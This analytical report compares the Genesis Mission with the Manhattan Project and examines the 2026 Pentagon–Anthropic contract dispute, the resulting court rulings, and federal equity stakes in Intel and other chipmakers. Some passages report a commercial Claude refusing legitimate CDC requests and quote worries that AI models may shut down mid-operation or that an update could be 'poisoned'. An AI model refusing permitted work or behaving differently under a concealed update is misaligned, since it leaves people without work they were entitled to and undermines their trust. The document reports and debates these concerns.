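The argument that Genesis differs in kind from the Manhattan Project starts with their goals. Fermi's $6,000 funded work on a nuclear chain reaction, which a bomb needs. Genesis is meant to improve science by using AI as equipment. In Nuwer's *Darío Gil* (2026), Gil calls AI and quantum computing "the new scientific instruments of our time" and compares them to telescopes and microscopes. Slides from Lawrence Livermore (LLNL, 2026), the laboratory where the technical director of Genesis works, describe combining "frontier industry capability" with the department's expertise. The government's scientists use the most capable models, which the companies build.

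Private firms did much of the Manhattan Project's work, so the involvement of companies in Genesis doesn't by itself show that the two projects differ. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But DuPont built what the Army wanted and had no reactor business of its own, whereas OpenAI would be training its next model whether or not Genesis existed.

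Genesis also differs on secrecy outside its weapons work. In an article published the day after the launch, Gil and the physicist Kathryn Moler argued that scientists using AI should open their data, methods and code to public scrutiny, and that funders should encourage open-source models. Aschenbrenner wanted to keep such things secret. He also wanted the government to be ready for an intelligence explosion that might take only about a year, while Gil describes Genesis as a "decade-long endeavor". Ethan Klein, the federal chief technology officer, expects that eventually "any federally funded researcher will have AI in the loop", according to GovCIO Media's *More agencies join Genesis Mission to further AI enabled research*. Spreading AI through the country's laboratories fits the Action Plan, which treated slow adoption as the main obstacle.

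The second case is stronger. The first mostly shows that Genesis would be useful to a president who had already decided on a national project. Genesis doesn't give a president authority over the companies or a reason to use it. It may make a national project less likely, since a government with access to the best models has less reason to take over the companies that make them. The first case would be stronger if the department began training general-purpose models that could compete with the companies' best, or if the companies had to give Genesis a say in their training plans in return for federal land, power or data.

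### Genesis on the six features

| Feature | Manhattan Project | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Who directs the work | The Army | The Energy Department runs the platform; companies direct frontier training |
| Who pays and owns | Congress paid, and the government owned the plants and the bombs | Congress and partners pay; companies own the frontier models |
| How to secure the work | Secret sites and vetted staff | Vetted users and cybersecurity rules for the platform, with nothing for the companies' own servers |
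| Who belongs | The United States, Britain and Canada | Federal agencies, American laboratories, universities and companies |
| What the lead is for | Getting the bomb before Germany | More productive science, cheaper energy and better weapons |
| What could slow development | Officials' decisions | Lack of money |

Genesis comes closest to the Manhattan Project in its weapons work, where the government directs the research, owns the results and keeps them secret, as it did before it had AI. Allies have even less of a role than in the Action Plan, since the order only requires Kratsios to identify opportunities for international scientific collaboration "to the extent appropriate". Much of the medical research fits Amodei's essay, but he wanted to offer the benefits to other countries in return for backing democracy, which Genesis does not do.

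Genesis never adopted most of the means proposed in The Project, so calling it a distortion of that plan would be a stretch. So far, only its budget has clearly limited it, and a larger budget would remove that limit however risky the work had become. The Department of Energy is operating under a stopgap law that holds spending at 2026 levels until December 11, 2026.

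## Pentagon contracts and the question of who commands the models

Genesis gives government scientists access to models that companies build. The Pentagon buys models from the same companies for intelligence and war. That arrangement broke down in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to allow two uses of Claude and the government tried to shut the company out of federal work.

A state can deal with an AI company as a customer, a director or a commander. A customer buys a model that the company has already decided to build, on terms both sides accept, and either side can walk away. A director decides which model the company trains next. A commander decides what people do with a finished model, and nobody outside the government can overrule it. A state can command without directing, just as an army can order rifles from a catalog without having helped design them and still decide where soldiers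 aim them, with no say for the manufacturer.

Aschenbrenner's Project would make the government both director and commander. Amodei's 2024 entente left the companies private and did not settle who would command.

### What the Pentagon bought

In July 2025, the CDAO announced awards of up to $200 million for each of the four companies, without committing the department to spend the full amount. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) describes them as two-year prototype contracts. The companies were to develop work processes run by AI agents for use across the department's missions. The CDAO called its approach "commercial-first", meaning it starts with what companies already sell.

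Even a company that received the full amount would get $100 million a year, roughly 1.4 percent of what OpenAI spent on computing in 2024, so the contracts give the Pentagon little influence over what a company trains.

Claude reached the government's classified networks by a different route, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, on partners' platforms since March 2025, four months before the award. These details come from Judge Rita Lin's account of the undisputed facts in the later dispute, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amodei says Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the classified networks, where Claude helped with intelligence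 analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

Anthropic has little control over a Claude Gov model after delivering it. The Pentagon or one of its contractors runs the model, and Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. Anthropic's limits on military use existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

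### Bombers and airliners

Under Aschenbrenner's Boeing-style arrangement, the government would specify the models, pay for them and control their development. The Pentagon had a little influence over specifications, since Claude Gov is a custom product and Anthropic responds to the department's feedback. But neither the 2025 announcement nor the facts in Lin's order show the Pentagon deciding how large a frontier model should be, what abilities it should have or when its training should start. Investors and other customers paid for nearly all of the training.

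Situational Awareness uses the example of Boeing, which built bombers before its airliner, but Claude began as a commercial product and got a military version later. The Pentagon's position was closer to that of a customer buying a commercial product with minor changes for military use.

The Boeing comparison fits better on the question of who commands the models. Boeing's contracts do not restrict which targets a bomber may hit, and in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that AI companies give the military the same freedom.

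### The ultimatum

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. Its terms for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It kept two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human. Both limits had been in its military terms from the start.

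On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's contracts for AI services. Meanwhile, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded drafts by email. On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

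Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute made the same complaint to Reason (2026). But the threats could be consistent, since a company that made most of an army's ammunition and reserved the right to refuse some orders would be both essential and a risk. The government's later behavior is harder to explain. On March 2, Michael completed a memo describing Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat", and two days later he emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

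The Pentagon came closest to taking command of a frontier developer by law when it threatened to use the Defense Production Act. How much control it would have gained depends on which restrictions Hegseth wanted removed. If he meant only two contract clauses, deleting them would have given the Pentagon command of the models it already had. But if training had also made Claude refuse to select targets, and he wanted that restriction removed too, Anthropic would have had to train a different model under government direction. Hegseth never invoked the act, so no court had to decide whether it allows the government to require that.

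Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phaseout for departments that relied on it. Hegseth then announced the designation and told everyone who does business with the military to end "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense.

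The department could have bought from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Hegseth went well beyond that by telling other companies whom they could deal with. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* notes that neither of the laws he relied on authorizes such a boycott, and that Claude was still running on the Pentagon's classified systems during the war with Iran.

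### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts on March 9. Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26. On April 8, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". The two courts later reached opposite results.

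| | California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on the Pentagon's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Danger it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
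| Result | Lin voided the designation and blocked the federal ban and the boycott | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain |

Lin relied heavily on changes in the government's explanation. In mid-March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. His second declaration, a week later, omitted that claim, and the government eventually argued that its real worry was a future update that Anthropic had "poisoned". It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The remaining justification was the government's distrust of Anthropic. In his memo, Michael had based much of this distrust on the company's statements to the press, so Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against protected speech. She stressed that the Pentagon could still choose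 any supplier it liked.

Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the appeals court's hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao joined Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, which is quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of a remote switch did not reassure him, because the Pentagon could not keep using systems "trapped in amber" and Anthropic would train every new version.

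Katsas's point about updates is a serious problem for anyone who wants the state to command models without directing their training. Unlike a rifle, a model has behavioral tendencies that its developer shapes. A customer that needs a new model every few months therefore depends on the developer's judgment, even if it controls every copy it has bought. Aschenbrenner could take this as an argument for putting the government in charge of training. The Pentagon instead chose to buy from other companies, which also train their own models.

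Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law for subversive and deceptive acts, not for "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The majority's reading is hard to limit, because every developer shapes its models' behavior through training.

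The two rulings can coexist because they interpret different laws, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But they conflict on the First Amendment: Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic for what it said, while the majority thought the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term. The government acted the day after Amodei's public refusal, which supports Lin's view, but negotiations had also visibly failed by then. The boycott is better evidence of punishment because the Pentagon did not need it to remove Claude from its own systems.

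On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court decides, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and its unrelated business with military contractors.

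### The case for the Pentagon

Americans elect a president and a Congress to decide how their armed forces fight. Courts enforce the laws that limit those decisions. A company that sets its own limits adds a private veto to these public checks, and voters can't remove its chief executive. People who like Anthropic's two limits might object to a supplier that refused to let its models help defend Taiwan because its chief executive wanted to sell in China.

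The practical case is also strong. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. No commander would want to do that during an attack. A department with four AI suppliers might also have four lists of forbidden uses, and its staff would need to know which model each tool used before an operation.

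Models can also refuse legitimate work when nobody intends them to. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A delay that is tolerable in an office could get people killed in combat. Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

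The Pentagon also had a specific reason to doubt Anthropic. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports in the case record describe as the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. This made Michael wonder whether the software might stop working in a future operation. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, still thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that such a supplier creates, though he accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

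Aschenbrenner's argument for a public chain of command supports the Pentagon's position almost directly. Hegseth complained about "unelected tech executives", and Aschenbrenner had warned against leaving superintelligence to "a random CEO". In a footnote, he calls the government's possession of the biggest guns an "enormous civilizational achievement" because it let people settle disputes in court. Hegseth and Michael also hold offices that require Senate confirmation, the safeguard Aschenbrenner suggested for the leaders of his Project.

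Aschenbrenner trusted the chain of command because laws, courts and officers restrain it. Those restraints work only if the law covers what AI can do.

### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic's strongest argument is that existing law often doesn't prevent mass surveillance of Americans. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei points out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. These records once had limited use because no agency had enough staff to read them all, but AI can combine them into a detailed account of nearly anyone's life. The Pentagon could therefore promise to use Claude only lawfully and still carry out much of the surveillance that worries Amodei.

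His objection to autonomous weapons is more limited. He thinks they may eventually prove critical to national defense, but that today's models are too unreliable to choose targets without a human. Anthropic offered to help the department make the models more reliable, but he says the department did not accept.

Amodei also denied wanting a veto over operations. Anthropic's two limits covered broad categories of use. The company stated them before signing and offered to leave if they were unacceptable, which is quite different from sabotage. The department had worked under the limits for about two years without calling them a security risk, and during that time it had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

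The limits on state power that Amodei added to the entente in his January 2026 essay, including the one on domestic mass surveillance, support this refusal. The 2024 version of the entente had no such limits and would have supported it much less. The government included the 2026 essay in the official record of its decision, and Lin quoted from it. Amodei published the essay in the middle of the negotiations, so it partly states his bargaining position. But Anthropic's contract limits predated the essay, so he did not invent the principle for the dispute.

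The two refusals should be judged separately. A manufacturer is well placed to say that its product is not reliable enough for a particular job, and that objection should weaken as the product improves. Whether the government should be able to assemble files on its citizens is a political question, on which Amodei has no more authority than any other voter. Congress could settle it with a law binding every supplier and administration. Until it does, the company can reasonably decline to take part and the Pentagon can reasonably stop buying from it, but neither side's best argument justifies trying to destroy the company's other business.

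### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them had raised Anthropic's concerns. Hegseth's January instruction applied to all AI contracts, so Google, OpenAI and xAI presumably had to accept the same clause in any new agreement.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The terms reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal message that leaked on March 4. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologized for the message's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. He added that even OpenAI had later called its announcement confusing.

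Amodei was criticizing a competitor that had just replaced his company, so his description warrants some skepticism. A technical safeguard can in principle be stronger than a contract clause, because software can block a request that a clause only forbids, but it can be weaker if the customer can switch it off or if it doesn't cover the disputed uses. Neither condition can be ruled out from the reported phrase, so it is unclear whether OpenAI obtained real limits or only the appearance of them.

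OpenAI's agreement shows that one company's refusal is a weak check on the state. Anthropic could keep Claude out of a surveillance program, but it could not stop another developer's model from doing the same work. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did former judges, retired military officers and several technology trade associations. The Pentagon got much of its bargaining power from the lack of common terms among developers, and Aschenbrenner's merged laboratory would have taken that power away.

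### What the dispute adds to the nationalization debate

The 2026 debate over nationalizing AI companies is mostly about who owns them. Ackerman and Sanders want full or partial public ownership, and the R Street Institute opposes both. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that ownership is a poor guide to who commands a company, because a government with enough influence can get a good deal of obedience without buying a share. The government owned no part of Anthropic, but it could threaten most of the company's defense business. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its revenue from military contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

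Public ownership would probably have prevented the dispute, but only by removing the party that could refuse. If the state had owned Anthropic, Hegseth would have made his demand to another official, and the public might never have heard about it. This is awkward for Ackerman, who supports public ownership partly to protect people's freedom. His proposal would need an independent body with the power to refuse a minister or a general. Anthropic could refuse in this case because it was privately owned, but its refusal depended on its leaders' views and their willingness to lose money.

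Nationalization is also less likely when the government has other suppliers. Hegseth could drop Claude because he could buy from OpenAI, Google or xAI. If only one company had a model that the military badly needed, the government would be much more tempted to use the Defense Production Act or take the company over. A market with only the two or three leading developers that Aschenbrenner expected would bring the government closer to depending on a single company.

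In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and gave selected organizations access to it for cyber defense. Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on April 17. According to news reports from around that time, which Lin cites, NASA and the National Security Agency were starting to use the model. The government wanted the model and became Anthropic's customer again, even though the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency, was still defending in court its designation of the company as a threat.

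## Government shares in chipmakers

In August 2025 the Commerce Department took a stake of nearly a tenth in the chipmaker Intel and promised, with some exceptions, to vote as Intel's directors recommended. The Pentagon did almost the opposite in 2026, when it tried to control Anthropic's models without owning any of the company.

Ownership is a claim on a company's value, while control is the power to decide what the company makes, where it makes it and who can buy it. Ordinary shares come with some of both, but a government can have either one alone. The US government holds a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto major business decisions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *How the Government Invests*. That share gives it more formal control than its 433 million shares of Intel do. The government can also use grants and export licenses to influence a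 company it owns no part of, as it did when it negotiated a cut of some chip sales to China.

### The terms at Intel

The Biden administration had pledged Intel about $7.8 billion for American factories under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and Fortune (2025) reported that $2.2 billion of it had reached the company. Intel also expected $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the Pentagon. The Trump administration agreed to release the unpaid money in exchange for stock. These figures come from Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that American companies file with regulators after a major event:

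| Source of the money | Amount | Shares | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grant, paid at closing | $5.70 billion | 274.6 million | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave, paid over time | $3.17 billion | 158.7 million, held in escrow | $20.00 |
| Total | $8.87 billion | 433.3 million | $20.47 |

The total came to 9.9 percent of the company. Intel warned investors that the government might become its largest shareholder.

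Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* that the government got no board seat at Intel and no right to inside information. It must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, but it may vote as it likes on anything that would break the agreement or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. That exception could be broad, since a shareholder proposal to stop making military chips would presumably qualify, but a tenth of the votes is rarely enough to decide an outcome alone.

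The government also received warrants, which give it the right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips that other companies design, falls below 51 percent within five years. The warrants discourage Intel from selling most of the foundry, because a sale would let the government buy cheap stock at the other shareholders' expense.

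In return, the government gave up some control, so it has less say over Intel's factories as a shareholder than it had under the original grant. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for August 27 lists the conditions that Commerce removed from the grant. Intel no longer had to reach project milestones before it was paid, follow workforce policies beyond what the law requires, or share cash from projects that did unusually well. Commerce kept the limits on expanding chip production in certain foreign countries.

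### What the government paid

Trump wrote that the United States had paid nothing for the shares, which he valued at about $11 billion. He was roughly right if Intel was going to receive the grants anyway, in which case the cost fell on Intel's other shareholders, whose stakes shrank. If Intel was going to miss its milestones, the government spent money it could have kept. Including the $2.2 billion Intel already had, federal spending was about $11.1 billion, or $25.50 a share, almost exactly Trump's valuation.

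The investment has done very well on paper. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) values the 433.3 million shares at about $61 billion on June 22, 2026, and about $24 billion on November 6. The November value is about $55 a share, some $15 billion above the $8.87 billion purchase price. The government could not have sold at the June peak, because the agreement barred any sale before late August 2026.

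These totals include shares that were still in escrow. The 274.6 million shares delivered at closing were worth about $15 billion in November. The escrow terms are also oddly generous to the government. If it never paid any of the Secure Enclave money, for whatever reason, it would still get half the escrowed shares for free, worth about $4.4 billion at the November price.

### Pressure before ownership

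Documents from a shareholder lawsuit describe how the government got these terms. In early August 2025, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China, and on August 11 Tan met him in the Oval Office. According to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED, a Commerce Department lawyer named David Shapiro then told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", because the president expected to announce the deal that Friday. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later.

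*USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports that the board materials also mention the benefits of "having a friend in this administration", including help with customers. The shareholder, Richard Paisner, calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, such as the immediate release of the grants. Both could be true, since people often negotiate under threat. The full meeting notes are still under seal at Intel's request, so it is hard to judge how much the board won. A hearing is due on December 10, 2026.

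The government had this influence over Intel before it owned any shares, through grants it had not yet paid, the president's public attacks and the prospect of help with customers. Companies that needed the government less fared better. Wccftech reported at the time that officials planned to spare Micron and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from similar demands, after TSMC reportedly threatened to give up its $6.6 billion award.

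### Later stakes in chip companies

Intel is by far the largest federal stake in the chip industry, but Commerce has arranged others:

| Date | Company | Federal money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | xLight | $150 million | Lasers for chipmaking machines |
| May 2026 | IBM | $1 billion | A factory for quantum chips |
| May 2026 | GlobalFoundries | $375 million | A second quantum foundry |
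| May 2026 | Seven developers of quantum computers | Up to $638 million | Better quantum hardware |
| July 2026 | GlobalFoundries | Up to $300 million | Optical links beside AI processors |
| July 2026 | Kepler | Up to $245 million | Memory for AI |
| July 2026 | Multibeam | Up to $140 million | Stacking and connecting chips |
| July 2026 | Extropic, Thintronics, OBSIDIA and Aeluma | Up to $189 million | New processors and materials, and detection of counterfeit parts |

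The xLight figure comes from Nazzaro (2026), *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, announced the May deals in *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies* and the July deals in *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*. Both rounds were letters of intent, which are weaker commitments than final awards, and in each case Commerce was to receive a "minority, non-controlling" stake. In exchange for its quantum funding, GlobalFoundries agreed to give up about 1 percent of the company, according to *Trump Administration Pivots to Buying Stakes in Critical Sectors*.

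By December 1, 2026, the government had stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Many of these companies are in minerals.

The government may take a stake in Nvidia next. White House officials have asked people to take Trump's remarks about a stake seriously, but he had not raised it with the company by December 1, and nobody had disclosed a size, price or date, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal*. A stake in Nvidia would be harder to justify than the one in Intel. Intel needed money to build factories, whereas Nvidia designs the world's most sought-after AI chips and has no trouble raising money. Nvidia does need Washington's permission to export, and Primack thinks Trump already has leverage over its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

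### Proposals for shares in AI developers

In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed Public Wealth Fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and reports that Anthropic was staying out. In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to American sovereign funds, compared with Senator Sanders's 50 percent. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites the Financial Times for Altman's idea.

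The difference matters for control as well as money. A 5 percent holder can collect dividends and raise objections at the annual meeting, while a 50 percent holder with ordinary voting rights can block nearly anything and, with one small ally, replace the board. Unlike the chip deals, donated shares would not fund anything new, because the developer would receive no money for computing power.

OpenAI seems to have pitched a 5% government stake to ease political pressure over the risks of its models and over who shares in the profits (Wang, 2026, *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington*). Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. If AI moves a lot of income from workers to the owners of a few companies, public shares are a simple way to give some of it back. A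 tax on profits could do the same without making the government a part-owner of the companies whose models it tests.

A government that owns part of a developer loses money when it delays that developer's next model. With a 5 percent stake, the loss would be small compared with the federal budget, but officials who boast about their returns might still be reluctant to order a delay. If only OpenAI gave shares, the government would also have a financial reason to favor OpenAI over Anthropic, with which it is already in court.

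### Factories, customers and Taiwan

When the deal was signed, Intel was already spending $100 billion to expand its American factories, including a new one in Arizona (Converge Digest, *U.S. Takes 9.9% Stake in Intel with $8.9B Equity Investment*, 2025). The $5.7 billion paid at closing helped fund that expansion and arrived sooner than it would have under the grant. But the earlier agreement had already set that money aside for Intel, and the new terms no longer tied it to milestones. The stake may have kept some construction on schedule, but it is hard to identify a factory that exists because of it.

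Intel's foundry also needs customers, because a leading-edge factory loses money unless it runs close to full. Scott (2026), in *U.S. Government Takes Equity Stake In Intel*, reported that Intel had deals with Google and Tesla by June 2026. The two companies may have chosen Intel for its technology, because other factories were full, or to please the White House. Shapiro's hint about customers makes the last explanation plausible, but it is not evidence that anyone in government called Google or Tesla.

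Dependence on Taiwan will fall when companies like Nvidia can have their best chips made elsewhere in large numbers. Fifteen months of federal ownership could not have achieved that, since a chip factory takes years to build and longer to run well. The warrants may be the most useful part of the deal for this purpose, because they make it costly for Intel to give up on manufacturing. However, TSMC's factories in Arizona suggest that the shares were not essential, since TSMC has been building them with help from a CHIPS Act grant and the government owns none of the company.

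### A strategic bottleneck or a source of leverage

Supporters of the government's shareholdings have a respectable argument. The whole country would suffer if a war cut off Taiwan's chips, but no investor earns a return by preventing that, so private companies will build too little capacity at home. Public money can fill the gap, and if taxpayers bear the risk, they should get some of the profit. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick likewise said that America should get the "benefit of the bargain", and in Intel's announcement he connected the deal to American "dominance in artificial intelligence". The voting terms at Intel also keep politicians from running its factories. The July awards support the argument best, because memory, packaging and optical links constrain AI hardware and each award has a technical purpose.

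The argument against the stakes is that they give politicians influence over companies without a clear plan for using it. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, called the Intel stake "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund", which suggests an investment portfolio more than a plan for chips. Roytburg found no single public ledger of the holdings, and notes that the 2008 bank rescue had a special inspector general and a congressional oversight panel. She also reports that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel stock in March 2026. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets. Even so, a president should not profit from a rise in the stock of a company he can send customers to.

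The stakes also face legal objections. Of the agencies that hold them, only the Development Finance Corporation, which invests abroad, has clear authority from Congress to own shares, according to Roytburg. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who drafted the foundation of the CHIPS Act, said the law was never intended to let the government take a large stake in Intel or any other major company. Commerce presents the newer stakes as a condition of funding, which is easier to defend for a new award than for Intel, whose grant agreement was already in force. Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration might find the deal unauthorized or void. Paisner's lawsuit also alleges that Intel's board had no authority to issue the shares (Berg, 2026, *Intel Caved To Feds' 'Extortionary' Stock Demand, Suit Says*).

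The case for public money in chipmaking is strong, but most of it applies equally to grants. Shares add a chance of profit, and the government's profit on Intel has been large so far. In exchange for those shares, however, it gave up conditions that would have helped it secure the factories. Evidence from Intel's boardroom also makes the worry about political leverage hard to dismiss, although that leverage did not depend on owning stock.

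### Shareholding and the two plans

Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei asked the government to become a shareholder. All the chip deals together, including the quantum awards, come to about $12 billion, while Aschenbrenner expected Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. Congress had appropriated most of the $12 billion before Trump returned to office. Aschenbrenner cared less about where companies made the chips than about where they used them. He compared foreign chip factories to foreign uranium deposits, and foreign AGI data centers to nuclear weapons built and stored abroad. By that reasoning, a stake in Intel is useful but matters less than keeping AGI data centers in the United States.

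Taiwan and the Netherlands would be partners in Amodei's coalition, sharing a chip supply chain and adding their factories to the coalition's strength. The federal stakes, by contrast, are meant to build up American suppliers, and allied governments have no part in the Intel agreement. The closest thing to allied participation came from a private company, Japan's SoftBank, which agreed to buy $2 billion of Intel stock four days before the government's deal, as Intel (2025) announced. Intel, which earned 76 percent of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, warned that having the US government as a major shareholder could expose it to foreign subsidy laws and other restrictions abroad.

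## Allies, China and the size of the lead

A country that buys American AI might run the same models on the same chips as a country allied with the United States in AI. But if the buyer disagrees with Washington, it can only complain or buy from another supplier, whereas the United States sometimes needs an ally's consent.

The Quebec Agreement, which Aschenbrenner uses as a model, was an alliance in this sense because it gave Britain a veto over American use of the atomic bomb. Amodei's 2026 coalition is looser because no member could veto an American decision, but members would take on duties to one another, such as mutual defense and keeping chips from adversaries. Amodei even wants them to go beyond what a seller would do for a customer and help each other through job losses, since an employment crisis can spread across borders.

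### The export program and the Gulf

The federal program that Trump ordered in July 2025 is meant to sell American AI abroad. Groups of American companies propose packages of chips, models, software and security, and the Commerce Department picks the ones it will support with diplomacy and loans. A foreign government can decide whether to buy, but buying gives it no say in American AI policy. By late August 2026 Commerce had not publicly named a winning package, so the program had not yet produced any customers.

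| Arrangement | What other countries provide | What they get | Whose consent the United States needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec-style pact | Scientists, factories and money | A share in building superintelligence | Its partners', before using it on others |
| Amodei's 2026 coalition | Chip controls, safety rules and limits on repression | Chips, defense and AI's benefits | Nobody's, since each member keeps full authority over its own affairs |
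| American export program | Money | Chips, models and software | Nobody's |
| Gulf data centers | Money, land and power | Licensed chips | Nobody's, though the hosts control the sites |

Customers have some advantages over allies. Brazil or Indonesia might refuse to join a bloc against China and still buy Nvidia's chips, and a country that runs its hospitals on American models has a reason to stay on good terms with the United States. But a customer has not promised to help in a crisis or to keep its government from misusing what it bought.

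The largest foreign deals so far are in the Gulf. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of power, a tenth of what Anthropic wanted the whole United States to add. G42, an Emirati company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, is building the campus, and OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate the first gigawatt. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s.

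Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness that the United States must build its clusters at home, "not in dictatorships that offer easy money". The Gulf deals are the clearest conflict between the dominance agenda and his plan. A host government controls the power supply and the police, and could seize the chips or copy the models on them. The danger would be greater if OpenAI trained a new frontier model in Abu Dhabi than if it only ran finished models for Emirati offices, because the host could then take the most advanced AI in the world, not just the finished models.

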